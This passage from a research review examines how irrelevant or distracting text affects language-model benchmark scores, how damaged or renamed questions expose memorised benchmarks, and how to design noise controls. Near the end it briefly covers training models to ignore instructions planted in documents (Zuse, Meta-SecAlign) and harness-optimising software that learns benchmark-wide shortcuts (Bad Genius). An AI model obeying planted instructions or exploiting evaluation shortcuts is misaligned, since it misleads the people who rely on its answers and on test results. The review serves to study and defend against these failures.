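To estimate how much of each measure was due to luck, Zhang and colleagues drew simulated "clean" and "noisy" sets of answers at random from the real clean answers, so the sets could differ only by chance. They calculated both measures for these sets, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the measured values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, measured instability was 6.7 points, of which luck accounted for 2.1, leaving the 4.6 in the table. Measured worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points, of which luck accounted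 for 10.6.

The researchers caution that this subtraction is only an approximate correction. To check the worst-tail figures, they used half of the answers to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss. The losses were 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, slightly more than the subtraction gave, so the large losses on some questions are real, even for a model whose average barely moved.

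### What a steady average can hide

Instability adds gains and losses together, while the change in the average is the gains minus the losses. This makes it possible to separate them, at least roughly:

gains = (instability + change in average) / 2

losses = (instability − change in average) / 2

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change because the model gained about 2 points on some questions and lost about 2 on others. GPT-5.5 gained about 1.4 points on some questions and lost about 1.1 on others.

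An unchanged score rules out a shortcut that the noise breaks only if the noise never helps. If g is the gain, the earlier equation for the drop becomes:

drop = λ(1 − c) + (1 − λ)a(1 − d) − g

With GPT-5.5 and made-up words, g is so small that it could offset the loss of only a minor shortcut. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, g is about 11 points, so the average would not have fallen even if the noise had removed a shortcut that added 8 points.

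A tester can't conclude that a model used a shortcut on a question just because its answer turns wrong under noise. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26 points on a tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions, even though the noise blocked no shortcut.

### Which answers change

Different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on average. Each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.87 between two halves of its answers, so sampling noise can't explain the lack of agreement between models. A test designer therefore can't solve the problem by removing the noise-sensitive questions, because they differ from model to model.

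Ambiguity did not explain the changes either. Three language models judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, and their judgments had almost no correlation with the changes in GPT-5.4's accuracy. Its accuracy tended to change more on questions where its answers had varied without noise, but that variation did not predict whether noise would raise or lower accuracy.

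Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect, but the changes they caused in GPT-5.4 had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.24. The type of text mattered too. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, random webpages and earlier rounds of questions and answers, and GPT-5.4's changes on MMLU-Pro under different types had an average correlation of 0.37. A placebo change therefore needs to match the real noise in both length and type, or it may affect different questions.

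### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In its main example, the model should complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model calculates the token's probability, by 1.1. If all other logits stayed the same, a drop of that size would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of their previous value. The single word "Calculator" lowered the logit by only 0.2, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8.

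The models still retrieved what they knew about Germany. The researchers traced part of the loss in accuracy to a small group of attention heads that shift some attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then contribute less to the right answer, "Berlin". They also promote words from the irrelevant sentence, but that was not the main reason they contributed less. When the researchers stopped about ten of these heads from reading the added text, the models regained on average 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks.

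So irrelevant text can lower accuracy by drawing attention away from the question, without interfering with any shortcut. It is unclear whether the same attention heads explain the changes in much larger models such as GPT-5.5, especially since the made-up words contained almost nothing meaningful for those heads to promote.

### More distractors or more similar ones

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) introduced CogLoadBench to measure the effect of noise that, unlike made-up words, resembles the question. Each prompt contains one target problem and distractor problems of the same general kind, then repeats the target question. The researchers varied either the number of distractors or their similarity to the target, using 200 target problems for each comparison.

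There are three tasks. In the maths task, someone gains and loses objects, and the model must work out how many are left. The contextual reasoning task gives a chain of five steps in which one thing turns into another, and the model must identify what the chain started with. The analogy task shows pairs of short codes, such as "ho" and "!ho", and the model must infer the rule and apply it to a new code. Both similar and dissimilar distractors require different reasoning from the target, but only similar ones share its subject matter.

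The table shows average accuracy for five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. "Few" means nine distractors in the first two tasks and four in the analogy task, and "many" means 49 and 19, respectively.

| Task | No distractors | Few, dissimilar | Few, similar | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 89.3% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 75.3% |
| Contextual reasoning | 93.3% | 93.8% | 97.8% | 78.6% |
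| Analogy | 75.5% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 38.3% |

In contextual reasoning, accuracy rose by 4 points with similar distractors. The question names the chain's end product, which identifies the right chain however similar the others look. In maths, the distinguishing details are easier to miss, as when the target is about Julia's scones and a similar distractor is about Julia's cookies. Llama3.1-8B lost 15.5 points in maths, while Qwen3-14B lost only 1.5.

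The drop in the analogy task from 52.3% to 21.0% is the largest effect of similarity, but the noise may not preserve the answer. The model must choose among three rules: put an exclamation mark before the code, put a hash sign after it, or enclose it in brackets. With dissimilar distractors, the model can use the subject matter to identify which examples belong to the question, since a question about places goes with examples about places. Similar distractors are also about places but follow a different rule, and under the prompt's instructions the model must ignore the numbers on the examples when working out the rule.

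A careful person might not know which rule to apply either. The score of 21.0% is well below the 33% expected from guessing among three rules, which suggests that the distractors misled the models. Each prompt had 15 example pairs, three of which followed the right rule. A solver who picked one pair at random and followed its rule would be right 20% of the time, which is close to the models' average. The result is therefore weak evidence about filtering.

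In the other two tasks, the number of distractors mattered more than their similarity. Increasing the number of dissimilar distractors from nine to 49 lowered scores by 12.5 points in maths and 15.2 in contextual reasoning. Making the nine distractors similar lowered the maths score by 8.1 points and did not lower the contextual reasoning score. But a fivefold increase in number is large, and there is no common scale for comparing it with an increase in similarity.

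### Contracts and scientific papers

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on real documents with stronger models. In one test, the model had to find the words in a contract that answered a legal question, with passages from other contracts mixed in. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the experts' answer.

| Added passages | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
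|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| 4 random | 61.1 | 73.5 |
| 4 similar | 50.1 | 64.4 |
| 19 random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| 49 random | 40.8 | 53.6 |
| 49 similar | 29.1 | 40.5 |

Four similar passages reduced GPT-5's performance about as much as 19 random ones. The researchers had excluded similar passages that experts had marked as answers to the same kind of question, so the drop is less likely to be due to a second correct answer than it was in the analogy task.

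Similarity had a smaller effect in a test with questions about scientific papers. Adding two papers on unrelated topics lowered GPT-5's score from 50.6 to 41.6. Adding papers on similar topics instead lowered it to 37.7, so most of the loss occurred even when the added papers were unrelated.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared unrelated and closely related noise on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 2,766 questions from 11 datasets covering answering from documents, reasoning, model behaviour such as social bias, and software tool use. Each question comes in four versions: clean, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with closely related but unhelpful material. Most of the added texts are over 12,000 tokens long.

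Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong model at the time but since superseded, scored as follows:

| Added text | Reported average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Random documents | 70.8% | 74.2% |
| Random chat | 62.5% | 67.3% |
| Closely related but unhelpful | 48.0% | 57.0% |

The reported average is a harmonic mean, which is 11 divided by the sum of 1/score over the 11 datasets. It gives extra weight to the lowest scores and so exaggerates the losses. With closely related noise, the harmonic mean drops 30 points, while the ordinary average drops 23. The exaggeration is greater for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the source of the study's headline drop of up to 80%. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4% to 6.3%, largely because its score on one dataset fell to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative loss of 45%.

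All seven models had their lowest average score with closely related noise, but its effect varied greatly between tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. In MultihopRAG, a model can easily mistake a related document for one it needs, whereas a maths problem already contains everything needed to solve it. The texts added to AIME25 were also much shorter than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

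The noise may sometimes have changed the answer. For datasets without suitable distractors, Lee and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write them, then used a language model to check that they neither changed nor gave away the answer. The checks removed only 2.7% of the samples. The checking prompt was also poorly suited to the distractors, which were long documents. It treated each one as a wrong answer option, which had to be a date if the right answer was a date.

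Lee and colleagues found some evidence that length alone does not explain the losses. When they mixed several types of noise and kept the total length constant, scores fell further than with any single type. They also sorted question-distractor pairs by similarity, and accuracy was lower and reasoning longer when similarity was high. But this comparison pools random documents, chats and purpose-written distractors, so the more similar distractors also differed in type from the less similar ones. CogLoadBench is better evidence on similarity because it keeps the target problem and the number of distractors the same.

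The two studies that used unrelated text agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Both tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where it lost 2.1 points with made-up words in *The Illusion of Robustness* and 2.9 with random documents in NoisyBench. The random documents in NoisyBench also made its reasoning longer. It lost 12.3 points with random chat, compared with 5.0 with closely related documents. Similarly, earlier questions and answers caused more instability in GPT-5.4 than webpages or made-up words did. Text that looks like part of a model's own conversation may be harder for the model to ignore, whatever the topic.

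### Longer reasoning

The studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, instability and worst-tail degradation both fell sharply. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Raising effort further, from medium to high, did not reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

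Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when questions included closely related distractors. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of shorter and longer answers. With the distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset tested. On clean questions, they were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others.

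These results are compatible because only Zhang and colleagues controlled how much the models reasoned. In the other comparison, the model determined the length of each answer, and it may have written more because it had followed a distractor. Suppose it writes 500 tokens when it finds the relevant passage at once and 2,000 when it follows a distractor first. The longer answers will be less accurate, but cutting them off at 500 tokens wouldn't help the model find the right passage.

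The noise also differed, since a related document can supply a plausible false lead, while made-up words give a model nothing to reason about. All the models in NoisyBench reasoned before answering, at high effort where that setting existed, and they still lost many points when given related documents. Reasoning therefore seems to protect models well, though not completely, against meaningless text, and less well against text that looks useful.

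### Resemblance and amount

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a simple model of how resemblance and amount combine. In their model, an answer is at risk as soon as one distractor attracts so much attention that too little is left for the relevant fact. Let q be the probability that a given distractor does not do this, N the number of distractors, and b the accuracy the model would have without the relevant fact. If the distractors act independently, then:

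accuracy ≤ b + (1 − b) × q^N

Suppose b is zero. If each distractor has a 1% chance of taking over, accuracy can be at most 90% with ten distractors and 37% with 100. If closer resemblance to the relevant fact raises that chance to 5%, the limit with ten distractors falls to 60%. For text so different from the relevant fact that it can't take over, q is 1 and the amount of text doesn't affect the limit. Real models have many attention heads and layers, so the formula is only a rough guide. It also leaves out other harms from long inputs, such as small losses that add up across unrelated sentences.

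When Ghaffari and colleagues kept the total length fixed, distractors in the same format as the target fact caused the largest drop. This agrees with the results on contracts, the averages in NoisyBench, and Mamba's low score in the KOSS experiments when distractors resembled the symbols to be copied. Pandia and Ettinger (2021) had already reported in *Sorting through the noise* that similarity in meaning made earlier language models especially prone to distraction.

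For a given amount of added text, how much distractors lower accuracy usually depends most on how closely they resemble the relevant material. The amount also matters, as the results for 49 distractors show, and in GSM-DC accuracy kept falling as more sentences of the same form were added. The exception in contextual reasoning suggests that overall resemblance matters less than whether the distractor shares the detail that identifies the right material, such as the name in the question.

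This makes it hard to design a control for noise, because the shared wording that defeats string matching can also lower the score of a model that uses no shortcut. A control that adds made-up words or neutral filler would underestimate this side effect. A fairer control would resemble the question just as closely but leave the shortcut working. In the puzzle about Sally the cat, the distractor "Every insect is not a vertebrate" makes string matching unreliable. "Every insect is a vertebrate" differs only by the word "not", but a model that searches for "vertebrate" would find two sentences that point to the right answer. If a model does much worse with the first sentence than with the second, resemblance and length are unlikely to be the reason.

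## Noise as a test for memorised questions

A noise control keeps the question answerable, so a model that does the real task should still succeed. To test for memorised questions, researchers instead damage a question until nobody could work out the answer from what is left, then check whether models still answer it correctly. A model that does has probably seen the question before.

Damage of this kind doesn't preserve the answer, so it isn't strictly noise. But it can reveal memorisation that answer-preserving noise often misses, because a model that has memorised a question may still produce the memorised answer when such noise is added.

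### Damaged programming and maths problems

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues tried this with three sets of 20 tasks in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025). Two sets came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The old set had been public for about ten years, while the new set appeared in March 2025, after the release of every model in the study. The third set came from MATH, a collection of maths problems from 2021.

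The researchers damaged each task in three ways, by simulating typing errors, deleting random words, or cutting off the end. They used ten levels of damage, up to 1.0. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, all since superseded. A program counted as correct if it passed the task's test cases, usually two or three, and a maths answer counted if it matched the stored one.

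| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean score | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Damage level at which the score halved | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Solved above level 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 | – |

Four researchers with strong coding and maths skills looked at samples and estimated how many they could understand. None expected to understand any programming task above noise level 0.5, or any maths problem above 0.4. They did not try to solve the tasks, so their estimates are only a rough guide to what people can do.

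The new LeetCode tasks were harder even without damage, but that alone doesn't explain the contrast. Above level 0.7, the models kept about 22% of their clean score on the old tasks. If they had kept the same share on the new ones, they would have solved about 65 of the 900.

However, the 900 attempts cover only 20 tasks, with 45 attempts at each, so three famous problems that the models always recognised would be enough to produce all 122 successes. The result is good evidence that the models knew some of the old tasks, but we can't tell from it how many.

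### Eager pattern matching

Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour "eager pattern matching". When a prompt has features of a familiar problem, the model answers that problem, even if the text no longer supports it or poses a different one. In their clearest example, all five models solved a task that was cut off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The full task is to reverse the digits of an integer, but the fragment contains nothing about reversing.

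The models also made this mistake on undamaged text. A famous LeetCode task asks for the median of two sorted arrays combined. The researchers changed it to ask for the separate medians of two arrays that might not be sorted. All five models solved the original task instead. But the new wording, "return the medians of the two arrays", is so close to the original that a model could have treated the plural as a typo.

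### Recognising a question or reconstructing it

A rival explanation is that the models are good at repairing damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters of every word in 418 sentences from recent news, which GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised. GPT-4's repairs removed over 95% of the difference between the shuffled and original sentences, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

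Shuffling keeps every letter, whereas deletion and truncation remove information. Success after shuffling is therefore the weakest evidence of memorisation. Success after truncation can be the strongest, if the missing part contains something a reader couldn't guess. The main figures in the Cambridge study average the results from all three methods.

Some of the study's own examples fit the rival explanation. Sendyka and colleagues list five damaged tasks that they say lack the information needed for a legitimate solution. In one, typing errors turned "sqrt", the command for a square root, into strings such as "xqrh" and "s@rf", but left the numbers and brackets intact. Anyone who guesses what the strings mean can restore the equation:

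√(1 + √(2 + √x)) = ∛(1 + √x)

The answer is 49, which makes both sides equal 2. Another example breaks off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x² − 3)", and the stored answer is "even". The visible function is even, since x and −x give the same value, so a model only has to guess how the question ends. A model can answer both questions correctly without having memorised the benchmark.

Sendyka and colleagues tested the rival explanation by writing a new task in the style of the median problem, in which models must say which of two sorted arrays was longer before they were joined into one. All five models solved the clean version. None solved the damaged version; three solved the median problem instead, and two wrote unrelated programs. The researchers report similar outcomes with other questions and conclude that attraction to familiar tasks is much stronger than error correction.

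The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests, because repairing text also depends on what is familiar. A reader who tries to identify a damaged question should combine how well each candidate fits with how common it is:

P(question | damaged text) ∝ P(damaged text | question) × P(question)

If the text fits an unfamiliar question ten times better than a famous one, but the famous one is 1,000 times more common, the odds still favour the famous question by 100 to 1. A sensible reader would therefore make the same mistake as the three models.

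A model can also recognise a question without having memorised its solution. It may identify the median problem from a few surviving words and then work out the program. The test can therefore show that a model has seen a question before, but not how much of its clean score depends on having seen it.

### Completing the exact wording

A stricter test is whether a model can supply the missing words exactly. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each maths problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and answered it correctly, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

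| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Skill at repairing text can't plausibly explain Qwen's 54.6%, because that skill would also have helped with the newer problems. Llama's score roughly indicates how often an ending is predictable without much memorisation. The test also distinguishes between older benchmarks, as Qwen completed only 0.37% of the problems in Minerva Math, an earlier public set.

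Qwen answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The MATH-500 result is more worrying than recognition alone, because the model could usually answer without seeing the whole question.

A negative result is much less informative, because a model can fail to complete a question's wording even if it was trained on that question. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detection methods on models that its researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions and then trained further with reinforcement learning. A method based on verbatim completion had an average AUROC of 54% to 55%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question from the training data than to one the model has not seen, so 50% is chance.

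### Before and after the training cut-off

Both studies rely on comparing older questions with ones too recent to be in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test material leaks into training, calls such comparisons "evidence, not proof". Newer questions may also be harder or differ in style.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the result depends on the form of the question. The researchers blanked out phrases in the abstracts of maths and physics papers and asked models to fill them in. OpenAI's o4-mini filled 49.7% of the blanks correctly in papers from before its training cut-off and 49.0% in later ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40.0% and 37.7% respectively. The models could therefore reconstruct many missing phrases in papers they could not have seen, and any help from memory was small.

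Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse on tasks published after their training cut-off. The rewording kept the solutions the same, but scores no longer dropped clearly after the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues warn that questions may have leaked even when scores don't drop.

The speed of decline is not a safe measure of memorisation, even though the Cambridge contrast is much larger than the gaps in the blank-filling test and the two LeetCode sets share a source and format. The models' scores halved sooner on MATH than on the new LeetCode tasks, although MATH had been public for years. Sendyka and colleagues suspect this is because the MATH problems were four to six times shorter. Short answers are also easier to guess. Two models still gave the right answer, 1, to a MATH problem that had lost all its words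 and numbers.

### City names instead of wrong options

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) also replaced text with unrelated material, but they did so to look for faulty multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and replaced the wrong options with city names such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. Three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose between the right answer and the three cities.

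| Benchmark | Original options | City names | Question masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 99.7% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 99.1% | 26.7% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 98.5% | 58.0% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 98.6% | 32.5% |

Song and Park use the term "noise injection" for replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones, but this makes the questions easier. A model can pick the only option related to the question without knowing the answer. A model that has memorised the answer will also get it right, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model memorised it. Only failures are informative, because a question that a model gets wrong when the alternatives are absurd may be flawed.

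The audit left 30 such questions for people to review. In 21 of them, the city names had caused the problem. Fifteen of these were negative questions, such as which option is not part of an atom, where Paris is also a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to be a plausible answer, such as Tokyo for a question about where to try blowfish.

The remaining nine questions had possible faults, including three wrong answer keys. In one question about rolling a three with a die, spreadsheet software had apparently turned the correct answer, 1/6, into "6-Jan".

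Experts had labelled 373 of the MMLU questions and found nine of them faulty. The city-name test flagged two of the nine and none of the sound questions. Its flags are therefore worth checking, but it missed most of the faulty questions.

Questions with wrong answer keys could also help to detect memorisation. One MMLU question asks for a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things, but the key gives the destruction of the ozone layer. A model that repeatedly chose this answer from the original options, over the correct one about a loss of animal food, might have memorised the key. Song and Park did not run this test.

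Their masked version is closer to the Cambridge method, because it replaces every token of the question with a mask symbol and leaves the options unchanged. The models still scored 58.0% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. The models may have memorised the questions, but Song and Park's explanation is that the options alone can reveal the answer. HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a passage, and the right one may read more naturally than the others. Masking new questions of the same kind in the same way would help to distinguish between these explanations.

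### Renaming the symbols in game rules

Renaming removes familiar words without removing information or adding anything the model must ignore. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested renaming in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* with 35 games, including chess and checkers. The model read a game's complete rules, written in a formal logic language, and a sequence of five moves, and had to list every fact about the resulting position.

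The researchers then replaced every name except the language's own keywords, using the same replacement throughout. For example, "cell" became "AoinIj6" in one version, "term12" in another and "openvessel" in a third. The rules still described exactly the same game. The table shows how often the whole position was right:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms | Unrelated words |
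|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points lower with random strings, a drop that was not statistically significant. On average, its answers overlapped slightly more with the correct positions, although fewer were perfect. GPT-OSS 120B lost four-fifths of its score. Some of that loss may come from how tokenizers split random strings, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had relied on knowing the games.

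Unrelated words lowered every model's score more than random strings did, and the difference was significant for all except Llama. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' ordinary meanings interfere with the rules. They chose neutral words about nature, places and objects, not words meant to mislead. Swapping familiar terms, such as "rook" and "bishop", would be a harsher test.

### What renaming can and cannot reveal

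Renaming tests whether a model relies on associations with the names. In a game called farmers, the written rules make a player lose goods of one type when buying another, probably because the rules' author forgot a rule. With the original names, the Gemini models tended to let the player keep the goods, as common sense suggests, and so gave the wrong position. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on this game rose from 15% to 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30% to 35%. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction expected if the names had led the models to use common sense instead of the rules.

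Added noise would not test this, because it leaves the familiar names in place. Renaming does not prevent copying or string matching. If "vertebrate" becomes "wumpus" everywhere in the puzzle about Sally the cat, a model can search for "wumpus" just as easily, so PrOntoQA's invented concepts did not block the shortcut by themselves.

Renaming is also an incomplete test for memorisation. It stops a model from reciting a stored answer, because the answer has to use the new symbols. But it leaves the structure of the rules unchanged, so a model might still recognise chess from the size of the board and the way the pieces move. Changing the names and numbers in maths problems, as GSM-Symbolic did, has a similar limit, and new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

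## Choosing the noise and checking that it works

The choices involved in building a noise control are easiest to follow on one small benchmark. Each item is a list of letters and digits, followed by a letter whose digit the model must give:

K 4 R 7 T 1 B 2
B → ?

The answer is 2. For each item, a program draws four different letters and four random digits, but by mistake it always asks about the last pair. A model that copies the last digit therefore scores 100%. Finding the B and reading the next digit is also string matching, but here it is the task itself rather than a shortcut.

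The simplest way to expose the copying is to ask about T instead. The list stays the same length, the model has no noise to filter out, and a model that copies will answer 2 instead of 1. A tester who can write new questions should try this first. But many benchmarks have only one question for each text, with an answer supplied by an expert. Adding noise lets the tester keep that question and answer.

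### Which symbols to add

Suppose the tester adds two distractors after the last pair. They could be hash signs, loose digits or whole pairs, so that the list ends in one of these ways:

B 2 # #
B 2 8 5
B 2 M 8 H 5

Three simple programs show which forms of copying survive. They copy the last symbol, the last digit, or the digit right after the last letter:

| Copying rule | Clean | Hash signs | Loose digits | Whole pairs |
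|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last symbol | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Last digit | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Digit after the last letter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A score of 10% is chance, since a random digit matches the answer in one item out of ten.

Hash signs are separate-alphabet noise, so nobody could mistake them for values, but a model can skip them all and copy as before. Loose digits look like values, but a fixed rule can still delete every digit that doesn't follow a letter. A reader could also take "2 8 5" for the number 285, so the instructions must specify that each value is a single digit.

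Adding whole pairs as noise blocks all three rules. Without the question, a model can't tell "M 8" from "B 2", and the answer stays the same as long as no added pair uses the letter B. However, the model also has to choose among more candidates of the same form. Noise usually does more harm when it resembles the real input, so even a model that never copies may lose points.

The choice of symbols also determines whether a filter-only test is possible. If the noise is hash signs or loose digits, the tester can ask the model to write out the list without them. Noise that can be filtered out this way can also be deleted by a model that then copies. If the noise is whole pairs, the model can identify the relevant pair only by doing the lookup, so a filter-only test would repeat the benchmark, and the tester has to measure the side effects with placebo changes instead.

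### How much to add, and where

Adding exactly two pairs to the end of every list puts the answer in a new fixed position, the third pair from the end. The number of pairs after the answer therefore has to vary.

Shuffling the added pairs among the original four, while keeping the original order, is not enough. With m added pairs, one of the original pairs still ends the list in 4/(4 + m) of the items, and that pair is always the one with the answer. Copying the last digit therefore scores:

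4/(4 + m) + m/(4 + m) × 1/10

It is better to control the placement. The tester puts between 1 and m added pairs after the answer, with each number equally likely, and scatters the rest before it. Copying from a fixed position then finds the answer in at most 1/m of the items and a matching digit by luck in a tenth of the others.

| Added pairs | Noise density | Last digit, shuffled pairs | Best fixed slot, controlled placement |
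|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 32.5% |
| 12 | 75% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 83% | 25% | 14.5% |

Higher density blocks more copying, but 20 added pairs make the list six times as long, and length alone can lower a score. The list also can't have more than 26 pairs without repeating letters.

A tester who wants to know why noise hurts performance should vary the amount of noise separately from how closely it resembles the relevant material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) partly does this, using one scale for irrelevant padding and another for distractors. But the distractor scale combines the number of distractors with how hard they are to distinguish, so it can't fully separate the effects of amount and resemblance.

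Random placement removes position cues but makes some items harder than others, because one list may have a single pair between the answer and the question while another has 20. The tester can use the same number of items for each position and record a separate score for each. These scores also help to explain a drop in performance. A model that copies the last digit should lose most of its points as soon as one pair follows the answer and few more as pairs are added, whereas a model that has trouble finding distant pairs should lose points gradually.

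### When the noise gives the answer away

Making every added digit differ from the answer would stop copying from succeeding by luck, but it would create a new shortcut, because the answer would become one of the rarest digits in the list. With 20 added pairs, a program that ignores the letters and picks a digit that occurs exactly once would be right about 30% of the time. If the added digits come from the same random draw as the original ones, the same program does worse than guessing. PrOntoQA's added sentence left a similar cue, since it used a concept that appeared nowhere else in the puzzle.

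This problem has occurred in practice. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) describes models that read a document and choose among fixed options. To teach them to ignore hidden instructions, Imam planted notes in the training documents. Each note named one of the options, but the correct answer stayed the same. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model chose the named option 0.2% of the time, down from 37.6%. But its accuracy was 81.7% with the notes and 75.6% without them.

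Every note named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule that option out. With four options, ruling one out raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%, and with two options it reveals the answer. The model chose the named option only 0.2% of the time, which was suspicious because a model that ignored the notes would sometimes choose that option by mistake.

Imam then let some of the training notes name the correct option. Accuracy with notes fell to 71.9%, compared with 75.5% without them. The model chose the named option 16.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% when there was no note. These figures look worse but are a better measure of how well the model ignores notes. They come from single training runs, and the second run also left out another part of the training data, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

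The position of the noise can also become a cue. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on inputs where the inserted instructions always came at the end learned to ignore the last sentence, even when it was the user's real request.

A model that first sees the noise during a test has less opportunity to learn such cues, although it could learn them from a few solved examples in the prompt. Imam recommends checking whether accuracy rises when the notes are present. A rise suggests a new cue but doesn't prove there is one, since even made-up words can raise a score. There may also be a new cue when accuracy doesn't rise, because the noise may lower accuracy enough to cancel the gain.

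### Checks before testing a model

The tester can catch many of these problems by writing each suspected shortcut as a program and running it on both the clean and noisy lists. Copying the last digit should score 100% on the clean lists and about 10% on the noisy ones. The tester should also try shortcuts that the noise may have created, such as copying from each fixed slot or choosing the digit that occurs once. A program that does the lookup correctly should score 100% on both versions. If it doesn't, the noise has changed an answer or the answer key is wrong.

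For ordinary text, no program can do the task perfectly, so people have to confirm that the noise hasn't changed the answer. They should answer the noisy items without seeing the key, because someone who only judges whether a statement looks irrelevant may miss another reasonable reading. The audit of the clauses added to maths problems showed that a clause its writer considers irrelevant can easily fail this check. People also need to check enough items, because even if they find no changed answers in 100, the true share of faulty items could still be as high as about 3%.

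Some tools now include such checks. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text changes and measures how well each one preserves meaning. A type of change that scores well on average may still produce some flawed items.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) checked its added context with models instead of people. For each question in a high school statistics set, 26 models gave 30 answers with the context and 30 without. The differences in accuracy centred near zero, so the context did not systematically help or mislead the models. This check is useful for a placebo change, but not for noise meant to block a shortcut. If models were using the shortcut, blocking it should lower their scores, so a tester who discarded every distractor that lowered scores would discard the ones that worked.

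### What the placebos in Bad Genius showed

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger lookup test that included placebo changes. They studied software that automatically improves an AI agent's harness, meaning the prompts, search rules and other code around the model. Such software can learn shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark, so testing the improved agent on new tasks from the same benchmark doesn't reveal them.

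Zhu and colleagues' Syn-Ledger benchmark has 320 tasks, each with a question about financial records and 12 documents. The model has to find the necessary amounts in two of the documents and do a short calculation, such as subtracting one period's budget from another's. The other ten are distractors with records of the same form that fail one of the question's conditions, for example because they cover the wrong period or were cancelled or superseded. The researchers rejected any task whose answer appeared as a number in the visible text, so a model can't succeed by copying it.

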